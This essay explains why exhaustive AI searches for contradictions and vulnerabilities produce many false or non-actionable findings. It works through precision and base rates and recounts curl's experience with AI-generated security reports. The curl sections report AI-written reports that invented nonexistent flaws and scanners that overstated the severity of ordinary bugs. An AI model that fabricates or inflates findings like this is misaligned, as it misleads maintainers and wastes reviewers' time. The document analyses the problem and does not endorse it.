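# Controlling false alarms when AI agents search exhaustively for anomalies and contradictions

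## What counts as a false alarm in an exhaustive search

False alarm control means keeping wrong or useless warnings from crowding out the ones that matter. Hospitals face this problem with bedside monitors, and security teams face it with intrusion detectors. AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) are a new source of false alarms. They can read every file, log line or pair of documents an organisation holds and report whatever looks wrong, for far less than a human reader would cost. A person still has to decide what to do about the reports.

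In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave two language models the privacy policies of ten popular apps, about 52,600 words in all, and asked for pairs of statements that logically conflict. With a minimal instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reported 44 contradictions. Two of the researchers checked them against the policies and accepted four. Such a list doesn't show which entries are valid, so the reviewer (whoever has to judge or act on the findings) must check each one against the documents.

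Many of the wrong entries are differences that don't amount to contradictions. WhatsApp's policy names an Irish company as the service provider for European users and elsewhere directs privacy questions to an American one. A model flagged the different names, but the two statements don't conflict. When the researchers added a precise definition of a contradiction to the instruction, GPT-5.2 returned 19 entries, five of which were real. Even the real ones can be debatable. In its policy, TikTok promises not to share personal information for "cross-context behavioral advertising", but elsewhere says it shares information with business partners for purposes that include advertising. The researchers accepted that pair because advertising in general might include the behavioural kind, though a company lawyer might disagree. They also scored borderline cases as false, which lowers the figures,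 and stronger models have appeared since they ran the test in January 2026, so a search today would probably do better.

Each entry on the list is a candidate finding: something that the search has flagged and that nobody has yet checked.

### Checking everything

An exhaustive search applies the same check to every item in a collection. Auditors have long used sampling instead, which Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, defines as applying procedures to less than 100% of the items in a population. Every item must have a chance of selection, so that the auditor can draw conclusions about the whole. In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2315* accepts some uncertainty in an audit because of the cost and time needed to examine all the data. Following up a suspicion is a third approach. For example, an auditor who picks out the high-value invoices is not sampling, according to the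 Singaporean accountants' body ISCA, because the other invoices had no chance of selection.

Checking a sample produces an estimate of how much is wrong, and following up a suspicion produces a few items that somebody already had reason to doubt. An exhaustive search produces a list of individual accusations, drawn from a collection in which most items are fine and nobody had a reason to look at them. The accuracy of the list is therefore a much bigger concern than when an auditor checks a few well-chosen invoices.

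An exhaustive search can also miss real problems. The PCAOB warns that an auditor may apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material misstatement, for instance because the procedure was the wrong one. In the privacy policies, two models, each run under two instructions, found 18 distinct real contradictions, and 15 of them came from only one of the four combinations.

What counts as an item also matters. A contradiction takes two statements, so the items in a contradiction search are pairs, and the number of pairs grows quickly. In *CLASH*, Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) searched a local government's personnel policies, whose 1,755 clauses form more than 1.5 million possible pairs. Their system retrieves the 25 clauses most likely to conflict with each clause, and a language model judges only those pairs. Most "exhaustive" document searches probably use a similar shortcut,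 and any real problem it skips is never judged.

### The four outcomes of a check

A check either flags an item or passes it, and the item either has the problem or does not, which gives four outcomes. Sami and colleagues report numbers for all four, because they planted 50 contradictions in the University of South Florida's personnel regulations and so knew what the search should find. Retrieval left 21,715 pairs of clauses, which a small, cheap model then judged, with instructions to keep any uncertain pair.

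| | Real contradiction | No contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 (true positives) | 506 (false positives) | 556 |
| Passed | 0 (misses) | 20,871 (true negatives) | 20,871 |
| Total | 50 | 21,377 | 21,427 |

The table leaves out 288 flagged pairs in which a planted clause was paired with a clause other than its intended partner. Sami and colleagues treat these pairs as a by-product of the planting and count them as neither correct detections nor false alarms.

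Four rates follow from the table. The base rate is the share of searched items that have the problem (50 of 21,427, or 0.23%). Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the search flags (50 of 50, or 100%). The false positive rate is the share of sound items that the search flags (506 of 21,377, or 2.4%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are real problems (50 of 556, or 9%).

So this check was wrong about fewer than one sound pair in forty, and more than nine in ten of its findings were false. Both statements describe the same 506 errors. The false positive rate divides them by all the sound pairs, of which there are a great many, while precision compares them with the real contradictions, of which there are few. The base rate connects the two:

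precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

With the numbers above, that is 0.0023 ÷ (0.0023 + 0.0236), or about 9%. Now keep the check and change the collection. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3% of the facts in Wikipedia conflict with something else there. A check with the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate, run on items with that base rate, would have a precision of 59%. Nothing about the check has improved. A vendor who advertises a false positive rate of 2% has therefore told the buyer very little about what will land on the reviewer's desk. (How precision moves as searches grow is the subject of the next section.)

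People constantly confuse these quantities, partly because the terms are confusing. The figure in the title of *99% False Positives*, an interview study of security analysts by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, is the share of alarms that are false, so it describes precision. It does not mean that the tools raise an alarm on 99% of harmless events, which would make them unusable. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses the stricter definition, with all benign items in the denominator. One minus precision is the false share of a given list. The false discovery rate is the expected value of that share, and statisticians use it to set a limit in advance.

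"False" in the table means "not on the answer key", and the key was incomplete. When Sami and colleagues rechecked the false positives remaining from a later stage of the same search, they confirmed three contradictions that were already in the university's real regulations. For example, one regulation lets the university terminate certain employees with no right to grieve, while another gives non-permanent employees a limited right to grieve. Counting the three pairs as true positives raises precision only to 9.5%. A search without planted problems has no answer key, so every number in the left-hand column depends on someone's judgement.

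### False, non-actionable and duplicate findings

Reviewers sometimes complain of a false alarm when the alarm was correct. The complaint is usually fair, but they use the term "false alarm" for several different faults.

A false finding, such as the WhatsApp entry, reports a problem that does not exist. In hospitals, moving or handling a patient can disturb a sensor enough to set off a monitor. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* lists this cause as motion artifact. In computer security, a badly written detection rule can fire on ordinary traffic.

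A non-actionable finding is correct but requires no action from the person who receives it. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives the example of a transient drop in a patient's blood oxygen that the monitor measures correctly but that needs no intervention. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, describe an alert that correctly reports a weak encryption key on a server that is already off the public network and about to be retired. Security analysts call this a benign trigger. Neither of the contradiction studies sorts its real findings by whether anyone needed to act, but a hypothetical example for documents is two policies that set different deadlines for the same form, when the organisation will withdraw one of the policies next week.

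Medicine has the most developed definition of "actionable." The international standard for alarms in medical equipment, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), calls an alarm condition clinically actionable if a panel of experts would agree that, to prevent harm, the operator must act within the time that the alarm's priority implies. False positives are never actionable, and neither is an accurate high-priority alarm about something that can wait, because its priority is wrong.

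The definition does not settle what counts as an action. Under the standard, assessing the patient can count, and so can changing an unsuitable alarm limit. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) adapts the definition for labelling alarm records at the Charité hospital in Berlin and excludes both. It counts interventions such as a change of medication or ventilation. A nurse who checks the patient and finds nothing to treat has therefore acted under the standard but not under the Charité rules. Klopfenstein and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms were actionable, and any such figure depends on whether the nurse's visit counts as an action.

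Other medical papers blur the categories. *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* counts false positives as a type of non-actionable alarm. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* says 80% to 99% of alarms are "false and/or clinically insignificant", while *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms* gives the same range for alarms that are clinically insignificant or need no intervention. A hospital cannot tell from that range whether better sensors would help. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* separates the categories more clearly, into technically false alarms, technically correct alarms that have no consequence, and alarms that are both correct and relevant.

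Duplicates need their own category. A duplicate reports a problem that the reviewer already knows about, like a monitor that keeps sounding over low blood pressure while the nurse is treating it. The IEC standard classes such alarms as non-actionable, which is reasonable at a bedside. In a long list of findings, that classification hides the fact that the first copy may be the most urgent entry. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a database server at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, setting off 1,101 alerts, 1,069 of them for the same kind of login attempt. Document search can also produce duplicates mechanically, when clause A retrieves clause B as a possible conflict and B retrieves A. When Sami and colleagues removed these reversed pairs from the results for the local government's policies, the number of pairs fell from 43,875 to about 31,000.

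### Why the remedies differ

Verification, a further check before a finding reaches the reviewer, can expose a false finding by considering more evidence. Policies often state a general rule in one clause and its exception in the next, so a checker that sees the neighbouring clauses can reject an apparent conflict that a checker given only the two sentences would keep.

Verifying a non-actionable finding only confirms it, since the weak key is still weak on the second look. It would help to know the recipient's situation, such as that the server is being retired, or to use a different threshold. *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms* attributes some non-actionable hospital alarms to limits that staff or manufacturers set too narrowly. Whether a finding is actionable, unlike whether it is false, also depends on who receives it and when. A rule to ignore all weak keys would therefore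 also hide those on servers that matter.

The supercomputing centre's records show that a better detector may not shorten an alert queue much. Yang and colleagues sorted 14.4 million network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01%, failed attempts for 27% and benign triggers for 49%. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. Even if every unexplained alert was false, a flawless verifier would have removed less than a quarter of the volume. The rest would have been correct alerts, most of which needed no action. This is one research centre with an unusually open network, so the proportions will differ elsewhere.

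Duplicate alerts can be grouped, but grouping can discard useful information. The centre's monitoring software merges repeated scanning alerts from one attacker into a single summary and drops the list of scanned machines. As a result, the researchers could identify the target directly in only 52% of the alerts. For many of the others, they had to reconstruct the target from connection logs, which the centre keeps for just two years.

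### Who pays for each mistake

A false alarm takes up the reviewer's time and attention. After automatic blocking, the supercomputing centre still had about 13,800 alerts a day for a security team of nine, or roughly 1,500 per person. Whoever runs the search pays for the computing but does not have to read the results.

A missed problem usually harms someone who never saw the list. If a contradiction between two policies is missed, an employee may follow one and unknowingly break the other, and the employer takes on the legal risk. During the 2021 break-in, the first alert came at 03:44 and an analyst cut the server off at 07:11. In between, the attacker used the server to guess passwords on machines outside the centre, whose owners had no say in how the centre handled its alerts. False alarms also make missed problems more likely, because people who receive many useless alarms respond more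 slowly to the rest or stop responding, which is known as alarm fatigue.

Any attempt to shorten the list shifts some of the burden from the reviewer to the employees who use the rulebook. When Sami and colleagues had a stronger model re-read the University of South Florida findings in context, false positives fell from 506 to six, but the model also discarded seven of the 50 planted contradictions. That is an excellent result for the reviewer, but in a real rulebook employees could still run into those seven contradictions.

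## How the share of false findings changes as search gets cheaper

The precision formula in the previous section follows from Bayes' theorem, a rule for working back from an observation to its cause. In a search, the observation is a flag and the possible cause is a real problem:

P(problem | flagged) = P(problem) × P(flagged | problem) ÷ P(flagged)

The left-hand side is precision, the probability that a flagged item has a real problem. On the right, P(problem) is the base rate and P(flagged | problem) is sensitivity. Both sound items and items with real problems can be flagged, so P(flagged) is base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

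Take 100,000 items, 100 of which have a real problem, and a check with a sensitivity of 90%. The check finds 90 of the problems. How many false findings come with them depends on how it handles the 99,900 sound items:

| False positive rate | Real findings | False findings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Higher sensitivity would hardly raise precision. A check that found all 100 problems at a false positive rate of 1% would still reach only 9%.

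Dividing the real findings by the false ones gives a simpler formula:

real ÷ false = (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

If real problems become ten times rarer, the false positive rate has to fall about tenfold to keep the same mix.

### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this calculation to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result by the accuracy of the test alone, ignoring how rare the condition is. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers log a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of one record in 50,000. A detector that caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. With a more realistic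 sensitivity of 70%, precision would be 58%.

Axelsson then grouped the records into 100,000 events a day. A false positive rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of around 2%. One security officer might manage to read 100 alarms a day, but Axelsson expected that nobody would still care about them. He advised comparing false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, because comparing them with the number of harmless events makes almost any detector look good.

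Axelsson assumed the traffic and intrusion figures and the officer's tolerance for false alarms. He inferred the tolerance from research on power stations, paper mills and other industrial plants because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. Several detectors with published results had false positive rates ten to 1,000 times higher than the scenario required, although the best came close.

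Axelsson also doubted that faster computers would help, since they would produce more audit data without a matching rise in intrusions. Ndichu and colleagues still describe this constraint as a main cause of alert fatigue, citing the tiny share of successful attacks among the supercomputing centre's alerts. Most of the other alerts were correct, though, so the figure only loosely supports Axelsson's argument.

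### Searching where problems are rarer

When every check takes an hour of an expert's time, people start where they expect trouble. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 items look suspicious and contain 80 of the 100 real problems. Checking only those, at a false positive rate of 1%, gives 72 real findings and 49 false ones, a precision of 59%. Once checks take little time, somebody will check the other 95,000 items. Those items add 18 real findings and 950 false ones. Precision for the whole list drops to 8%, even though the check's error rates have not changed.

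In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran AI-based and traditional security scanners on 24 actively maintained open-source projects and modules. Of the 6,442 warnings they sampled, 5,896 (92%) were false. OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped label the warnings, and the researchers checked samples of its work. The false share varied greatly between tools, and the lowest overall share was 9% for C and C++ code and 32% for Java.

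### Comparing pairs

A collection of n documents contains n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 1,000 documents make 499,500 pairs. If a contradiction checker wrongly flags 0.1% of the consistent pairs, it reports about 500 false contradictions. Doubling the collection to 2,000 documents produces almost two million pairs and about 2,000 false contradictions.

Doubling the number of documents gives the reviewer a much longer list of reported contradictions, but the effect on precision depends on how many of the added ones are real. If a typical document conflicts with one or two others however large the collection is, real contradictions double while false ones quadruple, so precision falls. If any two documents are as likely to conflict as before, both quadruple and precision stays the same. The first case seems more likely in a rulebook, where only a few documents deal with any one topic.

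Retrieval slows this growth. When a system such as Sami and colleagues' checks only a fixed number of close matches for each clause, the number of pairs it checks grows only in proportion to the number of clauses. Retrieval also raises the base rate, since two clauses about the same subject are more likely to conflict than two random ones. But as the collection grows, a fixed limit excludes a larger share of the possible matches, so the search may miss more conflicts.

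### Pooling repeated runs

AI models often give different answers when they repeat a task, so if runs are cheap, users may do many of them and keep everything that any run reports. Suppose each run independently flags 1% of sound items. After 20 runs, 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of sound items will have been flagged at least once. In the example above, that is about 18,200 false findings against at most 100 real ones.

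Real runs are not independent, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python image library, ten times with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Each run judged the same 8,115 places in the code and reported 125 to 147 of them. Together the runs reported 243 distinct places, including 56 that every run reported. Independent runs with the same average would have reported more than 1,200.

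Pooling the runs also found more real bugs. The 8,115 places included five vulnerabilities that Pillow's developers later fixed. A typical run reported one of them, and the ten runs together reported four. This suggests that the real findings grew faster than the list did, but five is a small sample, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether the other findings were real.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from a larger set of runs. Tal and colleagues ran five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models five times on each of ten small JavaScript projects and compared the findings with those of a conventional scanner. Across the configurations, one round of runs produced an average of about 71 findings that were not on the scanner's list, and five rounds produced 161. Matched findings could have grown by at most about 14%, since 134 of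 the 158 appeared in every round. Some of the unmatched findings were probably real. Tal and colleagues work for Snyk, which sells the scanner.

Two of those unmatched findings show why repetition is weak evidence. In one project, all 25 model runs reported a flaw that would let an attacker insert commands into a database query. The flagged function only prints the query and returns an empty list, so there was no database to attack. In another, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that was probably real and that Snyk's scanner had missed.

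Pooling different models can add more real findings than rerunning one model, because different models tend to miss different things. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 configurations of AI models and supporting software on a production codebase. Of the 265 confirmed security flaws, 14% were found by only one model. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors. The best single system caught 71 errors, while all the systems together caught 93.

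Together, the eleven systems on the leaderboard caught 22 more planted errors than Litvak's best system alone, but they made 3,641 comments, including duplicates, compared with its 512. Nobody checked how many comments were wrong, and some must have pointed to genuine errors in the original papers, so the effect on precision is unknown. A related problem arises when an agent tries many analyses and reports only the most striking result, but there the reader never sees the discarded attempts.

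### Scanning again after the fixes

Precision falls when a team fixes the real problems a scan found and then repeats it, because the false findings return. Suppose a team reviews the first list of 90 real and 999 false findings, fixes all 90 problems and runs the unchanged scanner again. At most ten real problems remain, but the same 999 false findings return, so precision falls from 8% to below 1%.

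When a traditional code scanner raises a false warning, a developer can add the warning's identifier to an ignore list so that the tool stops reporting it, according to the literature review *Barriers to Using Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools* (2026). But the list deals with one warning at a time, and many warnings are false for the same reason. In *Memoir*, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 865 alerts that CodeQL, a widely used code scanner, raised in 120 Java projects, and found that about 96% were false. For one common type of web vulnerability, a single protection built into web frameworks explained more than 30% of the alerts, across more than 15 projects, so developers had to work out the same explanation repeatedly.

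Guan and colleagues' system stores such explanations and uses them to dismiss later alerts. In their test, 97.7% of its dismissals were correct, but dismissing every alert in the full set would have been correct about 96% of the time.

Ignore lists work less well for AI search because its false findings change from one run to the next. In the Pillow experiment, a second run on the same code produced an average of 32 findings that were missing from the first, so a team that had reviewed every finding from the first run would still have more to read.

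Broader matching catches more repeats but can hide real problems. DeepSec, an open-source AI scanner from the software company Vercel, compares each new finding with earlier ones by type and title, and keeps the earlier verdict if they match. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) points out that when a bug marked as fixed comes back, DeepSec leaves it out of the results and the scan finishes as successful. Teams could avoid many repeats by rescanning only the code that has changed, but a change in one file can create a flaw in another.

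### What pushes precision up

Better models make fewer mistakes about sound items. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's test, the frontier models had low false-report rates, although some much cheaper models found about as many real flaws. The false-report rate is the share of findings a model kept after reviewing its own work that were false or that the researchers could not confirm. It is close to one minus precision. Nobody can calculate a true false positive rate for a live codebase, because the number of sound places in it is unknown.

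A smaller share of false findings may also come from a model that reports flaws more cautiously. Measured against Snyk's reference list, Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort had a precision of 92% and found 68% of the listed flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the same effort had a precision of 63% but found 81%. Spending more did not reliably improve precision. The most expensive configuration, Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, had a precision of 70%. These models are now several generations old, and current ones probably do better on both measures.

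When computing is cheap, agents can use it to check findings as well as search for them. In the University of South Florida search, for example, a second reading removed almost all the false positives.

Precision can also be high because there is a lot to find. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, in 2,500 published AI papers. One copy of the model searched for mistakes and another removed reports that looked false. The system reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers checked all 316 reported mistakes in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. They chose the 60 from papers in which the system had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, so precision may be lower in the other papers.

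The system made about 0.9 false findings per paper in that sample. If the papers had contained a tenth as many real mistakes and the system had made the same number of false findings, its precision would have been about 33%. The researchers considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes potentially serious, so a reader who cares only about mistakes that might change results would find the list much less useful than they would expect from its 83% precision.

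### When more search improves the mix

Extra searching raises the precision of a list only if the new findings have a higher precision than the existing ones. The list with 90 real and 999 false findings has a precision of 8%, which is easy to beat. If the team next searches a neglected set of documents and gets 500 real findings and 500 false ones, the combined precision rises to 28%.

But the reviewer now has 1,499 false findings to read instead of 999. The share of false findings and their number can move in opposite directions. The number determines how many hours the reviewer spends on mistakes, while the share affects how seriously the reviewer takes the next finding, which is why Axelsson worried about an officer with only 100 false alarms a day. Running the same check on ten times as many similar items leaves the share unchanged and multiplies the number of false findings by ten.

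If the tool improves while the search expands, the share of false findings falls only if the ratio of sensitivity to false positive rate rises by a larger factor than the odds of a real problem fall. In the earlier example, precision was 59% on the 5,000 suspicious items. To match that on the other 95,000 items with the same sensitivity, the check would need a false positive rate of about 0.013%, nearly 80 times lower than before. A new model might achieve that, but cutting the price of the old one would not change its false positive rate.

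### The cost of searching and the cost of reviewing

Reviewing the findings of an AI scan can cost far more than running it. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, an open-source data transfer tool that has received many AI-generated reports. His October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), quoted an example from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings, or about nine cents per finding. At 30 minutes per finding and $72 an hour, reviewing them all would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000, or $36 per finding.

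These figures come from Contrast, a vendor of security tools that monitor running software, an alternative to scanning source code. Its staff did not review all 3,560 findings, so the $128,000 is an estimate. They used a simple setup with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an application that had already gone through years of security testing, which had presumably removed many of the real problems. Half an hour is probably more than an obvious duplicate needs, but a complicated report may take longer. Stenberg says each report to curl takes hours to days.

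Contrast also argues that smarter AI merely moves the cost from reviewing to computing. It estimated that a more careful scan of the same application, with a specialised agent for each type of vulnerability, would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in computing, but it never finished that scan. The company's results for a smaller application, with 50,000 lines, suggest that a careful scan can lower the total cost. The simple scan returned 36 findings for $3, and the careful one returned eight for $50. If each finding costs $36 to review, the total for computing and review is about $1,300 for the simple scan and $340 for the careful one. The careful scan also found the two clearest real vulnerabilities, which the simple scan missed.

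At the same $36, reviewing the findings from the 5,000 suspicious items in the worked example would cost about $60 per real problem. For the other 95,000 items, where problems are rarer, it would cost about $1,900 per real problem, even if the scan were free. A company might pay that to find a serious vulnerability, but probably not to find two policies that give different deadlines for the same form.

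## What happened when AI search reached open-source software

Anyone can download open-source code, scan it and send the project's maintainers a list of suspected flaws. The maintainers then have to work out which are real. The best public record of that work comes from curl, the data transfer tool that Stenberg leads. curl has about 176,000 lines of code and perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and servers.

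A bug is any defect in the code, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to cause harm. The confirmed rate for curl is the share of reports of suspected vulnerabilities that its security team, which receives the reports, judges to be vulnerabilities. This rate is a kind of precision.

### From invented flaws to real ones

curl used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for vulnerabilities that the team confirmed. In the early years the team confirmed more than 15% of reports. From 2025 it confirmed fewer than 5%, as people sent in AI-written accounts of flaws that did not exist, which maintainers call slop. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, dates the end of the bounty to February 1, 2026. The project also tried taking reports through GitHub, which hosts its code, but in March it went back to HackerOne, a platform for security reports.

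By April the share of reports that were confirmed had returned to 15% to 16%, at or slightly above its 2024 level, and many more of the other reports described a real bug. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. In late May, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

Better models probably explain much of the recovery, but curl had also stopped paying for reports a few weeks earlier, which gave people less reason to submit junk. The project's own figures can't separate the two effects. When Stenberg asked other maintainers on the social network Mastodon, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, git and the Linux kernel, described the same trend. Those projects are unlikely to have all changed their bounties at the same time, so the shared trend points to better models.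 The poll was informal, though, and maintainers with nothing to report had little reason to reply.

The team had more to read even though a higher share of the reports were confirmed. For every 100 reports it received in 2025, at most five were vulnerabilities and at least 95 were not. In the same length of time in spring 2026, it received about 200 reports, of which roughly 31 were vulnerabilities and 169 were not. That was at least six times as many vulnerabilities as in 2025, but also around 75% more of the other reports.

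Some of those other reports were useful. Stenberg later said that about 43% of reports in the earlier part of 2026 described "just a bug". About 15% were vulnerabilities, so around 40% were neither and evidently gave the team nothing to fix. He does not say how many of these were duplicates, descriptions of documented behaviour or plain mistakes. But he says that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring and that AI-assisted reports are typically accurate.

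### The Mythos scan

In May 2026 Stenberg received the results of a scan of curl's code by Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released the model only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding security flaws, and somebody with access had run the scan. The results listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, the security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug and found that the other three were false positives.

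Those three described shortcomings that curl's documentation already covers. The model had apparently understood what the code does but misjudged what curl guarantees to its users. Stenberg reports barely any false positives among about twenty other findings that the model had labelled as ordinary bugs.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. Five findings are too few to conclude much about the model, and curl was an unusually hard place to find anything new. Other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security and products from the companies Aisle and ZeroPath, had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. With the easier flaws gone, the base rate of flaws was lower, so even a better tool could have had lower precision than its predecessors.

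The short list also did not mean that little was left to find. The curl project expected to have published about 30 vulnerabilities in 2026 by the middle of the year, and by mid-November it had confirmed 81. Some of the later ones were presumably in the code that Mythos scanned. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, attributes 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year to Aisle's engineers, who check their tool's findings before reporting them. A single release in October fixed 22 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, rated one of these, reported by Anthropic, HIGH, the second-highest of curl's four severity levels and one it had not used since 2023.

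### The OSS Scanner batch

That report persuaded Stenberg to enrol curl in OSS Scanner, as he explained in his weekly email of November 14, 2026. Anthropic had launched the free service in October. It scans important open-source projects with the company's strongest models and sends the findings to the maintainers without human review.

On November 5 curl received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated MEDIUM and 44 rated LOW. The package also contained 23 findings labelled as ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet analysed when Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published its verdicts on the 45:

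| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong finding described a vulnerability in curl code that was correct. A maintainer who applied the suggested fix would have introduced that vulnerability.

The accuracy of the batch depends on what one asks about each finding:

| Question | Findings with the answer "yes" | Share |
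|---|---|---|
| Is there a real defect? | 41 | 91% |
| Is it a vulnerability? | 5 | 11% |
| Is it a vulnerability of the claimed severity? | 4 | 9% |
| Is it rated HIGH or CRITICAL? | 0 | 0% |

The third row is lower than the second because the team downgraded the one MEDIUM finding to LOW. All four percentages are correct, but they matter to different people. A developer who wants cleaner code would be pleased with 91%, but someone who maintains a product containing curl and is deciding whether to rush out an update would find nothing urgent in the batch.

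The 36 ordinary bugs were only partly false findings, because each was a real defect wrongly reported as a vulnerability. They resemble the accurate but over-prioritised hospital alarms that the IEC standard classes as non-actionable. The team did act on most of them, since only eleven of the reported bugs were still open on November 18. But an ordinary bug needs only a fix. For a vulnerability, the team also has to assess the severity, work out when the flaw entered the code, and write a public advisory with an entry in the CVE list, the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Mislabelling an ordinary bug as a vulnerability can lead the team to do some of this extra work unnecessarily.

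Stenberg notes that 11% is below the average for 2026. The comparison is not quite fair to the scanner, because curl had been raising its requirements for a LOW vulnerability and now classifies more far-fetched cases as bugs. The team might have accepted some of the 36 a year earlier. It is fairer to count bugs and vulnerabilities together, since the result then doesn't depend on where curl draws the line between them. Together they made up 91% of the batch, against roughly 58% of reports earlier in the year. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

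Even a real bug may not matter much. People usually report a bug because they ran into it, but an AI model can find one by trying sequences of commands and combinations of options that no real program would use. Stenberg (2026) complains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that issuing advisories for such cases protects nobody and makes more work for everyone who has to respond to them. After the November batch, he wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

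### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic, which developed the scanner, reports much higher accuracy. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partner organisations used Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May 22, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had produced 23,019 candidate findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

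Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. Most of them worked for six outside security firms, and Anthropic assessed a small number of the problems itself. The reviewers reproduced each problem and reassessed its severity. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be valid and 1,094 (62.4%) to be of high or critical severity. As at curl, the share confirmed depends on what is being counted, although the gap is much smaller here.

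The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because they cover findings of different severity. SecurityWeek, covering the May announcement, reported that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 findings of all severities. Of these, 1,752 were rated high or critical, so the firms had reviewed only about 150 of the nearly 17,000 that the model rated medium or low, less than 1%. All 45 of curl's findings were rated medium or low. The May figures are therefore good evidence about findings that the model rated high or critical, but very weak evidence about the rest.

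Anthropic multiplied 6,202 findings by the 62.4% rate from the reviewed ones to estimate that the model had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities. This estimate is sound if the unreviewed findings resemble the reviewed ones. A random sample would have made this likely, but Anthropic does not describe how it chose the 1,752 findings for review. If reviewers started with the most convincing cases, the rate for the others will be lower.

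The check that Anthropic commissioned before launching OSS Scanner has a similar limitation, because it covered only findings rated high or critical. It could hardly have revealed the problem curl had with LOW findings. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that professional security testers examined 97 findings from an early version, drawn from 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. Thus 99% of the findings were real, and 88% were both real and new. Anthropic did warn that reports may overstate severity or be wrong about what a project regards as a security problem.

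curl is also an unusual project. It has had five external audits, and people and AI tools scan it constantly, so serious flaws are probably rarer there than in most software. Anthropic cites two much larger hauls from organisations that searched their own code with Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, with a false positive rate that its team considered better than that of human testers. Both were Glasswing success stories that Anthropic chose to publicise. A neglected project might see a far higher confirmed rate than curl's 11%, or it might have maintainers who apply a different standard, and a batch from one project cannot settle which is typical.

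### What counts as a true positive

Anthropic tracks the programme on a public dashboard. Outside firms have reviewed a larger share of the candidates since May, but the unreviewed backlog has still grown from about 21,000 to about 31,600:

| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reviewed by outside firms | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,900 | 8% |
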